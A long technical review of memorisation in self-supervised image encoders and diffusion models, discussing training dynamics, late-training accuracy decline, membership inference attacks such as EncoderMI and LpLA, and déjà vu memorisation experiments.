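More training images also delay memorisation, and the clearest measurements come from image generators. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, 2025) trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, on sets of 128 to 32,768 small photographs of faces. The quality of the generated faces levelled off after about 100,000 steps, however many training images were used. Near copies of training images appeared later, with a delay proportional to the number of training images, at roughly 300 steps per image. Bonnaire and colleagues also solved a simplified model mathematically. As in the regression example, its training times are the inverses of eigenvalues. A group of large eigenvalues determines when general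 learning happens, and a group of small ones determines when memorisation happens.

They argue that repetition alone does not explain the delay. When every step used the whole dataset, models trained for the same number of steps had processed each image equally often, yet those with more images still memorised later. Likewise, in the regression example, each image has a tenth of the influence on each update when there are 1,000 images instead of 100, so its own feature takes ten times as many passes to fit. But encoders normally train with a fixed batch size, so a larger dataset also means more steps per pass. In the regression example, the extra steps make up for each image's smaller influence, and the number of passes needed stays about the same. The number of epochs is therefore a reasonable measure of how much an encoder could have fitted each image, at least when the batch size and learning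 rate do not change.

The number of passes over each image varies enormously between models. With batches of 512, 300 steps per image means the diffusion models were trained on each face about 150,000 times, nearly a hundred times as often as in the longest MAE runs. Copying a whole image is also a much stricter test of memorisation than a member gap. The diffusion models' losses on training and test images moved apart before any copies appeared.

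Larger diffusion models both learned and memorised sooner. In 2022, Xie, Zhang and colleagues found a related effect in masked image models, where larger encoders could do worse than smaller ones when data was limited. When they lengthened training on a tenth of ImageNet from about 2,000 to 8,000 passes, the scene-labelling score of an encoder with 87 million parameters fell from 44.2 to 42.1, while that of one with 49 million stayed at about 43.5. On a fifth of ImageNet, the best ImageNet classification accuracy was 84.4% for an encoder with 655 million parameters and 84.7% for one with 195 million. On the full dataset, the larger encoder did better, with 86.3% against 85.9%.

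The number of images seems to matter more than their variety. Xie, Zhang and colleagues trained one encoder on a tenth of the images from all 1,000 ImageNet categories and another on about the same number of images, nearly all those from 100 categories. The two encoders had almost identical training errors, errors on unseen images and accuracy after retraining. The first encoder also reconstructed new photographs poorly, and in one case failed to fill in a dog's eyes. All these models received a new crop and mask on every pass, so fresh views did not prevent overfitting.

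*Delving Deeper into Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling* (2023) reports that the benefit of training masked models on more images levels off at roughly 10 million images. Memorisation might continue to weaken beyond that point, but the experiments measured only the models' usefulness.

### Evidence that encoders learn in steps

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, found a similar order of learning in joint-embedding encoders. They began with Barlow Twins, a method that makes the outputs for two views of an image agree while keeping the individual output numbers uncorrelated. For a linear version of it, they worked out the whole course of training. The relevant eigenvalue, γ, is large for a feature that varies a lot between images but stays similar across two views of the same image. If the weights start small, the model hardly responds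 to a feature until training has run for a time T, given by

$$T = \frac{1}{8\gamma}\,\log\frac{1}{\gamma s_0^2}$$

where s₀ is the feature's initial strength in the model. After that, the feature's strength rises quickly to its final level. The logarithm changes slowly, so a feature with a tenth of the eigenvalue appears roughly ten times later. The loss therefore falls in a staircase, with each step adding one dimension to the model's outputs.

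A linear model trained on pairs of crops from 500 CIFAR-10 images learned in steps that closely matched the prediction. Simon and colleagues then trained a standard deep network, ResNet-50, with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. With small initial weights and a low learning rate, all three methods learned in clear steps. With ordinary settings the steps were less distinct, and two of the methods seemed to learn a few dimensions at a time, but the order remained visible. The theory was less successful at predicting exactly what the networks learned. Even with information from the trained network, its predictions captured only a little over half of the space that the outputs occupied.

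These results support the claim that encoders learn strong, common features before weak ones, but they do not show that the weak features belong to individual images. A feature can have a small eigenvalue because it is subtle or because cropping often removes it, even if it occurs in millions of photographs. Simon and colleagues point out that their theory works equally well with an unlimited supply of images, where no image would repeat and there would be nothing to memorise. They did not compare training images with unseen ones, and they left masked image models for later work. BYOL, another joint-embedding method, did not show the steps at first.

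Some useful features may be learned late. A companion blog post, Imbue's *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), mentions that the first few features sometimes represent the hue and saturation of an image's average colour. It suggests that self-supervised training takes so long because the later features grow slowly, and a classifier may need some of those. Stopping early to avoid memorisation could therefore also prevent a model from learning something useful, as stopping before the turning point would in the regression example.

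### Falling accuracy in the last layer

If late training fits individual images at the expense of general features, accuracy on new images should eventually fall. Qiang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization and Causal Explanation in Self-Supervised Learning*, looked for such a fall in five joint-embedding methods: SimCLR, BYOL, Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICRegL. They trained each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet and full ImageNet. Every five epochs they saved the network, trained separate classifiers on the outputs of an early layer and the last layer, and measured their accuracy on test images. They repeated each experiment five times.

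Accuracy from the early layer rose and then stayed level, while accuracy from the last layer peaked, fell and settled at a lower level. The same pattern appeared with four learning-rate schedules, including a constant rate, in tests of three methods on two of the datasets. Qiang and colleagues conclude that general features form in the early layers throughout training, while memorisation sets in abruptly in the later layers towards the end.

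They also looked for a warning sign that requires no labels or test images, and chose a quantity called coding rate reduction. The coding rate is an estimate of the number of bits per image needed to store a set of representations to a chosen precision, ε. For n representations of m numbers each, written as the columns of a matrix Z, it is

$$R(Z,\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I+\frac{m}{n\varepsilon^2}ZZ^{T}\right)$$

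Representations that spread out in many directions take more bits to encode. The coding rate reduction is the number of bits needed to encode all the representations with one code, minus the average number needed when each group of similar images has its own code. It is high when the groups lie far apart and each group is compact.

For example, suppose two images have the representation (1, 0), two others have (0, 1), and ε² is 0.5. Coding all four together takes 1.58 bits per image. Coding the two pairs separately takes 1.16, so the reduction is 0.42. If all four images have the representation (1, 0), coding them together or in pairs takes 1.16 bits per image, so the reduction is zero.

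Qiang and colleagues had no labels to define groups, so they treated every augmented view as its own group and assigned the other views to it in proportion to their similarity. The resulting curve rose and fell almost in step with test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it took about 4 seconds to calculate, compared with 93 seconds for training and testing a linear classifier.

The repair method, the Undoing Memorization Mechanism, starts with a fully trained encoder. It freezes the early layers and trains the later ones for another 200 epochs on the same images. Each update begins with a trial step that lowers the original self-supervised loss and makes the distribution of the last layer's features more like an early layer's. The method then adjusts the later layers so that, after such a trial step, the self-supervised loss is low and the coding rate reduction is high.

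The repair improved linear-classifier accuracy by 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points on four small datasets. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of SimCLR trained for 1,000 epochs from 70.4% to 73.1%, and that of BYOL from 74.3% to 76.5%. Object detection on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, improved by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Gains were much larger for encoders trained on deliberately unbalanced datasets and tested on images from another source. SimCLR's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 84.3% in the CIFAR-10 version of that test.

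Both parts of the method seem necessary. On CIFAR-10, matching the feature distributions alone improved SimCLR by 0.23 points, raising the coding rate reduction alone improved it by 0.15, and the full method improved it by 1.13. The extra epochs therefore probably don't account for the whole gain.

It is less clear that the method removes memorisation. If it did, it should help more after long training, when the encoder has had more time to memorise. Qiang and colleagues repaired seven methods on ImageNet, and the average gain was 1.8 points after 100 epochs and 1.9 after 1,000. The repair is itself further training on the same images, so repetition alone cannot cause the decline.

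In their ImageNet results, all 13 unrepaired methods were more accurate after 1,000 epochs than after 100, with SimCLR rising from 66.5% to 70.4% and SwAV from 68.8% to 75.3%. Accuracy may still peak and then fall within a single run, because a longer run can peak higher and, even after falling, end above a shorter one. But the comparison gives no reason to prefer 100 epochs to 1,000.

Qiang and colleagues use "overfitting" to mean a fall in test accuracy, and they never compare members with non-members. They calculate the coding rate reduction from training images alone, so it cannot provide that comparison either. In the four-image example, it falls to zero because all the representations become the same, which is the opposite of storing details about each image.

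### Loss of local structure

DINOv3 also got worse at some tasks during long training, but its developers explain the decline without memorisation. This type of encoder produces one representation for the whole image and one for each small patch. Classification uses the whole-image representation, while segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or surface, depends on the patch representations. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni and colleagues report that ImageNet classification kept improving throughout training for models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Segmentation began to decline after about 200,000 steps, and the larger model's segmentation results eventually fell below its early ones.

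The developers compared each patch's representation with those of the other patches in the same image. After 200,000 steps, a patch mostly resembled others close to it or on the same object. By 600,000 steps, it also resembled many unrelated patches, and patch representations had grown more like the representation of the whole image. Siméoni and colleagues attribute this to the part of the training loss that compares whole images gradually dominating the part that predicts individual patches. The encoder gets better at recognising what an image shows but worse at representing where things are.

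Memorisation is unlikely to have caused the decline in segmentation, given when the decline began. The encoder had processed about 820 million images by then, less than half a pass over its Instagram images, so it had not yet processed most of them. It had processed each ImageNet photograph about 64 times and could have memorised some of them, but ImageNet classification was still improving.

Siméoni and colleagues repaired the patches with a method called Gram anchoring. For a given image, the Gram matrix lists the similarity between every pair of patches. The method penalises differences between the encoder's current Gram matrix and the one from an earlier version of the network:

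$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\left\|X_S X_S^{T}-X_G X_G^{T}\right\|_F^2$$

The rows of X_S are the current patch representations, scaled to length 1, and those of X_G come from the earlier version. The representations can change as long as the similarities between them stay the same. Siméoni and colleagues added this penalty after a million steps, and segmentation improved markedly within the next 10,000. Earlier versions from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well, but one from a million steps, after the decline, gave worse results. This would be expected if later training damaged local structure that the early network had.

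Other developers have adopted both the explanation and the remedy. *HERO* (2026) anchors its encoder for microscope images of tissue to a version from 200,000 steps, because the decline had not yet begun at that point. The effects of anchoring vary between models, though. According to *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), a variant anchored to a DINO model made a smaller encoder much better at matching the same spot across views. In a larger encoder, it did not consistently improve this matching, but it made visual details easier to recover from the deeper layers. "Local structure" therefore covers several properties, and a remedy may restore one without the others.

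The decline also occurs in smaller models. In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that performance on segmentation and similar tasks got worse late in training for all 16 methods they tested, even as classification improved. They traced the decline in DINO to patches from different classes becoming harder to separate, and in MoCo v3 to patch representations varying in fewer directions, a problem known as dimensional collapse. Either problem could also lower the coding rate reduction, so a fall in that measure does not show which one an encoder has.

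Dai and colleagues tested for overfitting by training DINO on COCO and evaluating it on the same dataset. Its final segmentation score was still 4.0% below its best, so they conclude that overfitting did not cause the drop. The result rules out a simple mismatch between training and test datasets, but it is weaker evidence against memorisation, because an encoder that had memorised its training images could still do badly on other images from COCO.

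A more direct test would track the same task on members and on comparable non-members. If the encoder is losing local structure, its segmentation of both groups should get worse. If it is fitting individual images at the expense of general features, the decline should be larger for non-members. Neither Qiang and colleagues nor Siméoni and colleagues made this comparison. Without it, the accuracy that DINO loses by 1,600 epochs could also have either cause. Steady accuracy would not rule out memorisation, since in the regression example the member gap grew almost fivefold while the error on non-members stayed the same.

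## Contrastive encoders: similarity between views of one image, and stopping early

EncoderMI, a 2021 attack by Liu, Qu and their colleagues, was the first membership test for contrastive encoders, which learn by matching views of one image and separating them from views of other images. It scores an image by how similar the encoder's outputs are for different views of it. With more epochs, this similarity rose for training images and fell for unseen ones, while the encoder became more useful for classifying new images.

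### Scoring an image by its views

Every epoch trains a contrastive encoder further to produce similar representations for different views of each training image. For an unseen image, these representations are similar only to the extent that what the encoder learned from other images applies to it. To test an image, the attacker makes n augmented views, encodes each one and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of representations. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four views give six similarities, and the ten views that Liu and Qu normally used give 45. The table shows an invented example with four views.

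| Pair of views | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.91 | 0.82 |

A cut-off of 0.87 on the mean similarity would classify both images correctly. A single pair could mislead. Views 1 and 2 are slightly more similar for the non-member than for the member, perhaps because the two crops happened to show almost the same area.

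The simplest variant, EncoderMI-T, applies a cut-off to the mean similarity. EncoderMI-V sorts the similarities from highest to lowest and feeds the list to a small neural network, which can also use how spread out they are. In the example, the lowest similarity is 0.86 for the member and 0.69 for the non-member. EncoderMI-S uses a network that ignores the order of the similarities. As in the attack on masked autoencoders, the attacker uses a shadow encoder to choose the cut-off or train the networks.

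Liu and Qu trained their own encoders with the first version of MoCo, then attacked them. Each encoder was a ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50, trained for 1,600 epochs on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet or STL10 (a collection of mostly unlabelled photographs). Another 10,000 images from the same collection served as non-members. The table gives the results for an attacker who knows the training method, the architecture and the kind of images used. Precision is the share of images the attacker labels as members that really are members, and recall is the true-positive rate.

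| Dataset | Variant | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | V | 91.4% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | S | 83.1% | 80.8% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | T | 86.6% | 85.9% | 89.1% |
| STL10 | V | 90.1% | 87.2% | 94.1% |
| STL10 | S | 86.2% | 83.1% | 92.2% |
| STL10 | T | 88.7% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | V | 96.5% | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | S | 92.0% | 92.9% | 92.4% |
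| Tiny-ImageNet | T | 94.3% | 94.9% | 93.2% |

An attacker who knew none of these three things still reached 82% to 89% with EncoderMI-V. The STL10 comparison is less well controlled than the other two because its members came from the unlabelled photographs, which include kinds of animals and vehicles absent from the labelled photographs used as non-members.

The precision figures also depend on testing equal numbers of members and non-members. On CIFAR-10, EncoderMI-V mislabelled about 10% of the non-members as members. If only one in every hundred tested images were a member, precision would drop from 90% to about 8%.

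These accuracies come from very small training sets. Liu and Qu found that the attack got weaker as they enlarged the training set. In *A Unified Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder via Part-aware Capability*, Zhu, Zha and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack on encoders trained for 1,600 epochs on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images or all 100,000 from Tiny-ImageNet. Its accuracy was 61% and 62% against a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo, and 66% and 64% against DINO. Their attacker learned from half of the real members and non-members instead of a shadow encoder, which should have made the task easier. The larger training sets are therefore a likely reason for the lower accuracy, although other training settings differed too. Wang and colleagues found an even wider spread with heart recordings, from near chance to near perfect.

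### The test on a released CLIP encoder

Liu and Qu also tried EncoderMI on a CLIP encoder that OpenAI had released after training it on 400 million pairs of images and captions. OpenAI had not published the training set, so Liu and Qu could not be sure that any particular image was in it. They knew that OpenAI had collected the pairs using 500,000 popular keywords, so they searched Google for the 100 category names in CIFAR-100, such as "clock" and "bus", and treated 1,000 of the resulting images as potential members. They did the same with Flickr.

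For non-members, they needed images that CLIP could not have trained on. They downloaded another 2,000 images from each site, resized them and joined them in pairs to make 1,000 new images per site. The table shows the range of results across the three variants and three shadow datasets.

| Source | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 66.3–74.7% | 62.0–70.2% | 86.8–90.7% |
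| Flickr | 71.6–74.9% | 68.8–73.1% | 76.4–81.5% |

Liu and Qu conclude that CLIP overfits its training images, but they made the non-members by joining pictures, which could explain the result just as well. Random crops of a joined picture may show a clock in one view and a bus in the next. Any encoder that can tell clocks from buses will give those views different representations, even if it has memorised nothing. Running the same test on an encoder trained on neither group of images would help check this explanation.

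A simpler check uses no encoder. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that an attacker who knows nothing about the model should do no better than guessing. Here, a program that looked for the seam in each joined picture would probably do much better. *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* (Gomez, 2026) drew members and non-members from the same source, and a related attack using augmented images then had an AUC of only 51.3% on a model trained on 400 million pairs.

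### Stopping training early

Liu and Qu measured view similarity at different points in training on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to see whether shorter training would protect members. As training continued, the average similarity rose for members and fell for non-members. The members and non-members came from the training and test portions of the same dataset, so this result avoids the flaw in the CLIP test.

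Liu and Qu also measured the encoder's usefulness at each point by training a classifier on its representations of 10,000 other labelled CIFAR-10 images and testing it on CIFAR-10's test images. The accuracies of the membership attack and the classifier rose together, so stopping early made members harder to detect but left the encoder worse at classification. After the full 1,600 epochs, the attack was right about 91% of images. They show the earlier results only in a graph, without stating the values, so they give no figure for how much accuracy the classifier loses for a given reduction in leakage.

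The fall in similarity for non-members may be ordinary overfitting, but it could also arise because contrastive training pushes different images apart. As representations spread out, two views of an unseen image may become less similar without becoming harder to tell from other images. The contrastive loss on non-members could therefore still have been falling, and the improving classifier suggests that the encoder was still learning something general.

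As with the masked autoencoders, some of the difference may reflect too little training. Even the full run processed only 16 million images, compared with about 380 million for MoCo v3 in 300 epochs on ImageNet, so the downside of stopping early could be quite different for a developer with a million images.

The size of the training set matters as well as the number of epochs, since the attack got weaker when Liu and Qu added training images. This would not follow from the linear regression example, perhaps because that example leaves out a network's limited capacity, which has to be shared among more images.

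### The length of a representation

*When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether encoders with better representations also leak more. The team used three versions of MoCo to train encoders on 20,000 images for 2,000 epochs. The encoders were two sizes of ResNet and two sizes of vision transformer, the type of network that MAE also uses. To measure how useful the representations were, the team classified each test image by its 20 nearest neighbours among the training images (k-NN).

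They ran three existing attacks on these encoders. The first was EncoderMI, the second compared the image's representation with those of 2,000 other images, and the third gave the representation directly to a small neural network. The table shows the attacks' accuracy for two of the architectures on CIFAR-100.

| Encoder | MoCo version | k-NN accuracy | EncoderMI | Comparison with other images | Representation itself |
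|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | v1 | 42.7% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-18 | v2 | 52.3% | 59.2% | 67.4% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18 | v3 | 52.1% | 74.7% | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| ViT-Small | v1 | 41.6% | 51.8% | 49.4% | 50.8% |
| ViT-Small | v2 | 50.9% | 51.5% | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| ViT-Small | v3 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 65.8% | 78.8% |

In 2021, Liu and Qu fed the representation to a network in the same way. The network was about 50% accurate, and they concluded that a representation alone does not reveal membership. That may have been true of MoCo v1, but it is not true of v3, where the direct attack on the ViT-Small beat EncoderMI by almost 17 percentage points. A weak result from view similarity can therefore greatly understate how much an encoder leaks.

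The results for MoCo v1 are harder to reconcile. Liu and Qu reached 91% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, while Sun and colleagues got 49% with EncoderMI on the same dataset and a larger network. Sun and colleagues trained their encoders on twice as many images and gave the attacker fewer examples to learn from. They also reduced MoCo's queue of stored outputs to 16,384, whereas Liu and Qu kept the default of 65,536, more than six for each of their training images. Neither group tested which difference mattered, but 91% is not a typical result for MoCo v1.

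Sun and colleagues then looked at the length of the representations. For a representation v of m numbers, the p-norm is

$$\|v\|_p = \left(|v_1|^p + |v_2|^p + \dots + |v_m|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

When p = 2, this is the ordinary length, so the vector (3, 4) has length 5. In a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v2, non-members had longer representations on average than members throughout training. The loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the difference is a side effect of training.

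The LpLA attack fits one bell curve to the lengths for known members and another to those for non-members, then checks which curve is higher at the length of the image being tested. If members have an average length of 10 and non-members 12, both with a standard deviation of 1, the curves cross at 11 and the attack classifies 84% of images correctly. Sun and colleagues say an attacker without any known non-members could use images made of random pixels. However, such images may differ in length from photographs for reasons unrelated to membership.

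LpLA needs one query per image, while EncoderMI needs ten. LpLA also needs no neural network of its own. The table gives the accuracy of both attacks against a ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Attack | MoCo v1 | MoCo v2 | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | EncoderMI | 49.4% | 60.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LpLA | 49.6% | 72.3% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | EncoderMI | 51.2% | 62.7% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | LpLA | 49.6% | 76.5% | 96.8% |
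| Tiny-ImageNet | EncoderMI | 50.7% | 58.3% | 96.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LpLA | 50.1% | 76.9% | 98.2% |

Sun and colleagues also report the TPR at 0.1% FPR. The published values are very low, at most 3.3% for LpLA, but they appear to come from drawing a straight line from zero to each attack's result at its ordinary cut-off. In one CIFAR-100 test, the attack that uses the representation itself had a TPR of 72.8% and an FPR of about 21.7% at that cut-off. The line gives a TPR of about 0.33% at 0.1% FPR, almost exactly the published 0.336%. The other CIFAR-100 results for the three existing attacks follow the same pattern. The published values therefore do not show how the attacks would perform with a stricter cut-off, which could be much better.

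LpLA also seemed to work on encoders released by MoCo's developers. Its best accuracy was 78% against a MoCo v2 model trained for 800 epochs and 67% against a MoCo v3 model trained for 300. But the members came from ImageNet and the non-members from CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, so the attack may have detected the difference between the two datasets instead of membership.

### Better features and more leakage

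Sun and colleagues conclude that an encoder "inherently trades utility for heightened privacy risks". Longer training cannot explain the link between usefulness and leakage in their experiments, because they trained every encoder for 2,000 epochs. Network size probably explains part of it. On CIFAR-100 with MoCo v3, EncoderMI's accuracy was 75% for ResNet-18 and 95% for ResNet-50. A larger network can represent more features, both general ones and details of individual images, so usefulness and leakage can both increase without one causing the other.

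The MoCo versions differ in several ways. Version 2 has stronger augmentation and an extra layer in the projector. Version 3 adds another small network after the encoder and compares each image with others in the same batch instead of a queue. Sun and colleagues also doubled the batch size for version 3. Any of these changes could affect how closely the encoder fits its training images, separately from its effect on how useful the features are.

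In two of their CIFAR-100 comparisons, feature quality and detectable leakage did not rise together. With ResNet-18, k-NN accuracy barely changed from v2 to v3, but EncoderMI's accuracy rose from 59% to 75%. With ViT-Small, v2 improved k-NN accuracy by more than nine points over v1, while all three attacks stayed close to guessing.

Liu and Qu's augmentation experiment shows how an attack can create part of the apparent trade-off. They trained one encoder with blurring alone, then others with greyscale conversion, cropping, flipping and colour changes added one at a time. Classification accuracy and membership accuracy both rose, but each addition also made the encoder's training more like the attacker's test, which used those same four changes. If an encoder has never learned to match differently coloured views, EncoderMI has less to detect, even if the encoder has memorised its training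 images in some other way.

The number of training images is the clearest exception to the general trade-off between usefulness and privacy. Xie, Zhang and colleagues found that masked models trained on all of ImageNet were more useful than those trained on a tenth of it, and Liu and Qu found that contrastive encoders leaked less when they had more training images. A developer who can collect more images may therefore be able to improve both usefulness and privacy. With a fixed set of images, the early-stopping result suggests that the developer has to choose between them, at least when the set is very small. Liu and Qu found that training for more epochs improved the encoder but made its training images easier to identify.

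## ImageNet models that identify an object from its background

Membership attacks test whether an image was in the training set. Meehan and colleagues tested whether encoders also retain some of the content of their training images. They took a patch of background from a training photograph, such as water, and used the encoder's output for that patch to infer the hidden object, such as a black swan. This worked much better with an encoder that had trained on the photograph than with one that had not. For VICReg, the advantage roughly tripled between 250 and 1,000 epochs of training.

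### Separating memorisation from correlation

An encoder may associate water with waterbirds because many photographs show them together. Meehan and colleagues call this "correlation", and other encoders trained on similar photographs would learn it too. They call it "déjà vu memorisation" when an encoder links a patch of water to a black swan only because it trained on the photograph that contains both.

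To tell memorisation from correlation, they divided ImageNet into a target set, a reference set and a public set of 500,000 images. They trained one encoder on the target set and another, in the same way, on the reference set. Neither was trained on the public set. If both encoders reveal the swan in a target photograph, the cause is probably correlation, because the reference encoder was not trained on that photograph.

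The test requires photographs with a box drawn around the object. ImageNet has boxes for only some of its images (456,567 according to the paper's appendix, about 150,000 according to its main text). Meehan and colleagues split the images with boxes between the target and reference sets, and added images without boxes when they needed larger training sets. The two encoders shared some of the added images, but this doesn't affect the results because the test uses only images with boxes.

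For each test photograph, they cut out the largest rectangle that did not overlap any box, and skipped the photograph if the rectangle was smaller than 100 by 100 pixels. They passed this crop through the target encoder, found the 100 public images with the closest representations, and used the most common category among them as the prediction. They then repeated this with the reference encoder. Unless stated otherwise, the representations came from the projector, which engineers normally discard after training.

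The test works because two random crops of the same photograph in training may show different things, one only water and the other mostly swan. If the encoder has learned to match the two crops, its output for the water will be close to its output for the swan, and therefore to its outputs for other photographs of swans. The category names come from the labels on the public images.

### One photograph and four possible outcomes

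The table gives invented votes for a patch of water from a photograph of a black swan. Each entry is the most common category among the 100 neighbours.

| Outcome | Target encoder | Reference encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Black swan, 70 votes | Water snake, 45 votes |
| Correlated | Black swan, 70 votes | Black swan, 55 votes |
| Misrepresented | Water snake, 40 votes | Black swan, 35 votes |
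| Unassociated | Water snake, 40 votes | Pelican, 45 votes |

The photograph counts as memorised if only the target encoder gives the right answer, and as correlated if both encoders do. It is misrepresented if only the reference encoder is right, which can happen by chance because two training runs never produce identical encoders. If both are wrong, the photograph is unassociated.

In one photograph of a dam, the background crop included part of a concrete structure, and both encoders placed it near images of other dams. In another, the crop showed only water. The reference encoder placed this crop near images of sea turtles and submarines, but its neighbours in the target encoder were all dams.

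After 1,000 epochs, more than 15% of the images tested with VICReg were memorised and fewer than 5% were misrepresented. Meehan and colleagues used the misrepresented images to estimate how many images were counted as memorised only by chance. If training on a photograph made no difference, each encoder would be equally likely to be the only one that was right, so the two groups would be about the same size. They therefore subtracted 5% from 15% and estimated that VICReg memorised at least 10% of the training set.

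Both encoders are correct on correlated images, so subtracting the misrepresented share from the memorised share gives the target encoder's accuracy minus the reference encoder's. Training on a photograph therefore raised the chance of identifying its hidden object by about 10 percentage points on average. The true share of memorised images could be higher, because an encoder may retain details that do not reveal the object's category. The calculation does not show which images were memorised, and up to a third of those labelled memorised could have been labelled that way by chance. It also covers only photographs with bounding boxes and enough visible background.

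Some predictions were more specific than ImageNet's labels. ImageNet has a single category for badgers, but for two photographs of European badgers and two of American badgers, the target encoder's neighbours were all of the correct species. For photographs of aircraft carriers, the neighbours matched the direction the hidden ship was facing. Meehan and colleagues picked these examples by hand from the 40 most confident predictions in a category, so they do not indicate how common such detail is.

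They also produced pictures of the hidden objects with an image generator trained on the public set. For each crop, they averaged the representations of its five nearest public images and gave the result to the generator. The pictures can look very similar to the original photographs, but the generator cannot recover the original pixels because it works from an average of other images.

### The score at 20% confidence

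To compare training settings, Meehan and colleagues needed a single number. They first measured how confident each prediction was by how strongly the neighbours agreed. If q_c is the share of votes for category c, the entropy of the vote is

$$H=-\sum_c q_c\log q_c$$

and lower entropy means higher confidence. A vote of 90 to 10 has an entropy of 0.33, while an even split among four categories has an entropy of 1.39.

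The déjà vu score at 20% is the target encoder's accuracy on the fifth of the images where its predictions are most confident, minus the reference encoder's accuracy on the fifth where its predictions are most confident. Suppose the test covers 1,000 photographs. If the target encoder gets 140 of its 200 most confident predictions right and the reference encoder gets 80 of its 200 right, the score is 70% minus 40%, or 30%. The two groups of 200 may contain different photographs.

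A score of 30% therefore does not mean that the encoder has memorised 30% of its training set. VICReg scored 33%, but the estimate from all the tested images was about 10%. Meehan and colleagues chose the 20% level because VICReg's advantage over its reference encoder was roughly greatest there. Other methods might have their greatest advantage at a different level.

For the 1% of images with the most confident predictions, VICReg's target encoder was right nearly 95% of the time. Meehan and colleagues conclude that an attacker could use confidence to find the most heavily memorised photographs. But predictions can also be confident because some objects and backgrounds often appear together. Any competent encoder can confidently predict a basketball from a crop showing a basketball player, so the 95% is not a rate of memorisation.

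### Longer training and the linear probe

Meehan and colleagues trained VICReg on 300,000 images and saved the model at six points between 50 and 1,000 epochs. The déjà vu score rose from under 10% at 250 epochs to over 30% at 1,000. Meanwhile, the gap between a linear probe's accuracy on training and test images changed by only a few percentage points. In the caption to their graph, they call this change a significant decrease.

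All six versions came from the same run, so a falling learning rate could account for part of the rise.

Meehan and colleagues do not explain why the probe does not detect the change, but a difference between the two tests could account for it. The probe classifies whole photographs, and when the swan is visible, a memorised link between the swan and the water helps little. If a probe would classify 60% of the training images correctly without memorisation, and the encoder has memorised a typical 10% of them, the probe would already classify 60% of that tenth correctly. Memorisation could then raise its accuracy on the training set by at most 4 percentage points, an effect that other changes during training could easily hide. The déjà vu test hides the object, so memorisation can affect the answer much more.

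The probe can also create a gap, because researchers usually fit it to labelled images from the encoder's training set. It will tend to do better on those images than on new ones even if the encoder has memorised nothing. VICReg's projector outputs 8,192 numbers, and a linear classifier that sorts them into 1,000 categories has about 8 million weights. That is enough to fit many chance patterns in a small dataset, but fewer in a large one.

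This may explain why the probe gap fell by more than half when Meehan and colleagues increased the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 images, while the déjà vu score hardly changed. From the probe gap alone, the larger dataset would have seemed to solve much of the problem. Fitting the probe on a separate set of images and then comparing its accuracy on members and non-members would remove the probe's own overfitting, but the visible object could still hide the encoder's memorisation.

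The encoders trained for 1,000 epochs at every dataset size, so each image received the same number of passes. The flat déjà vu score therefore agrees with the linear regression example. It is harder to reconcile with Liu and Qu's finding that membership attacks were weaker on larger training sets, and with CLIP experiments in which memorisation fell as the dataset grew.

### Differences between training methods

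The déjà vu score varied widely between methods. The table also gives a linear probe's accuracy on new images, using either the projector or the backbone (the encoder itself). The supervised model, included for comparison, learned from category labels.

| Training method | Déjà vu score | Probe accuracy, projector | Probe accuracy, backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 8.0% | 54.3% | 59.4% |
| Supervised | 8.9% | 55.3% | 61.1% |
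| SimCLR | 10.0% | 44.2% | 54.1% |
| DINO | 14.5% | 26.3% | 55.7% |
| Barlow Twins | 30.5% | 33.7% | 54.4% |
| VICReg | 33.2% | 40.3% | 55.2% |

In these results, better encoders did not consistently memorise more. Of the five self-supervised methods, BYOL had the lowest déjà vu score and the highest backbone accuracy. SimCLR and Barlow Twins were almost equally accurate, but Barlow Twins had three times the déjà vu score.

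Meehan and colleagues say they do not know why the methods differ so much. One possible reason is that VICReg and Barlow Twins, which scored highest, both penalise correlations between their output numbers. Projector size may also matter, since VICReg's projector has three layers and outputs 8,192 numbers, while SimCLR's has two layers and outputs 256. Training the methods with identical projectors would help separate these explanations.

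Memorisation also depended on the settings of the loss within a single method. In VICReg, a weight called λ controls how strongly training penalises differences between the outputs for two views. Its developers recommend a value of 25, which was close to the value that produced the most memorisation. Larger values reduced the déjà vu score considerably while barely changing the probe's accuracy on new images. In SimCLR, memorisation was strongest within a narrow range of values for the constant τ in the loss and fell sharply outside it, again with little loss of accuracy.

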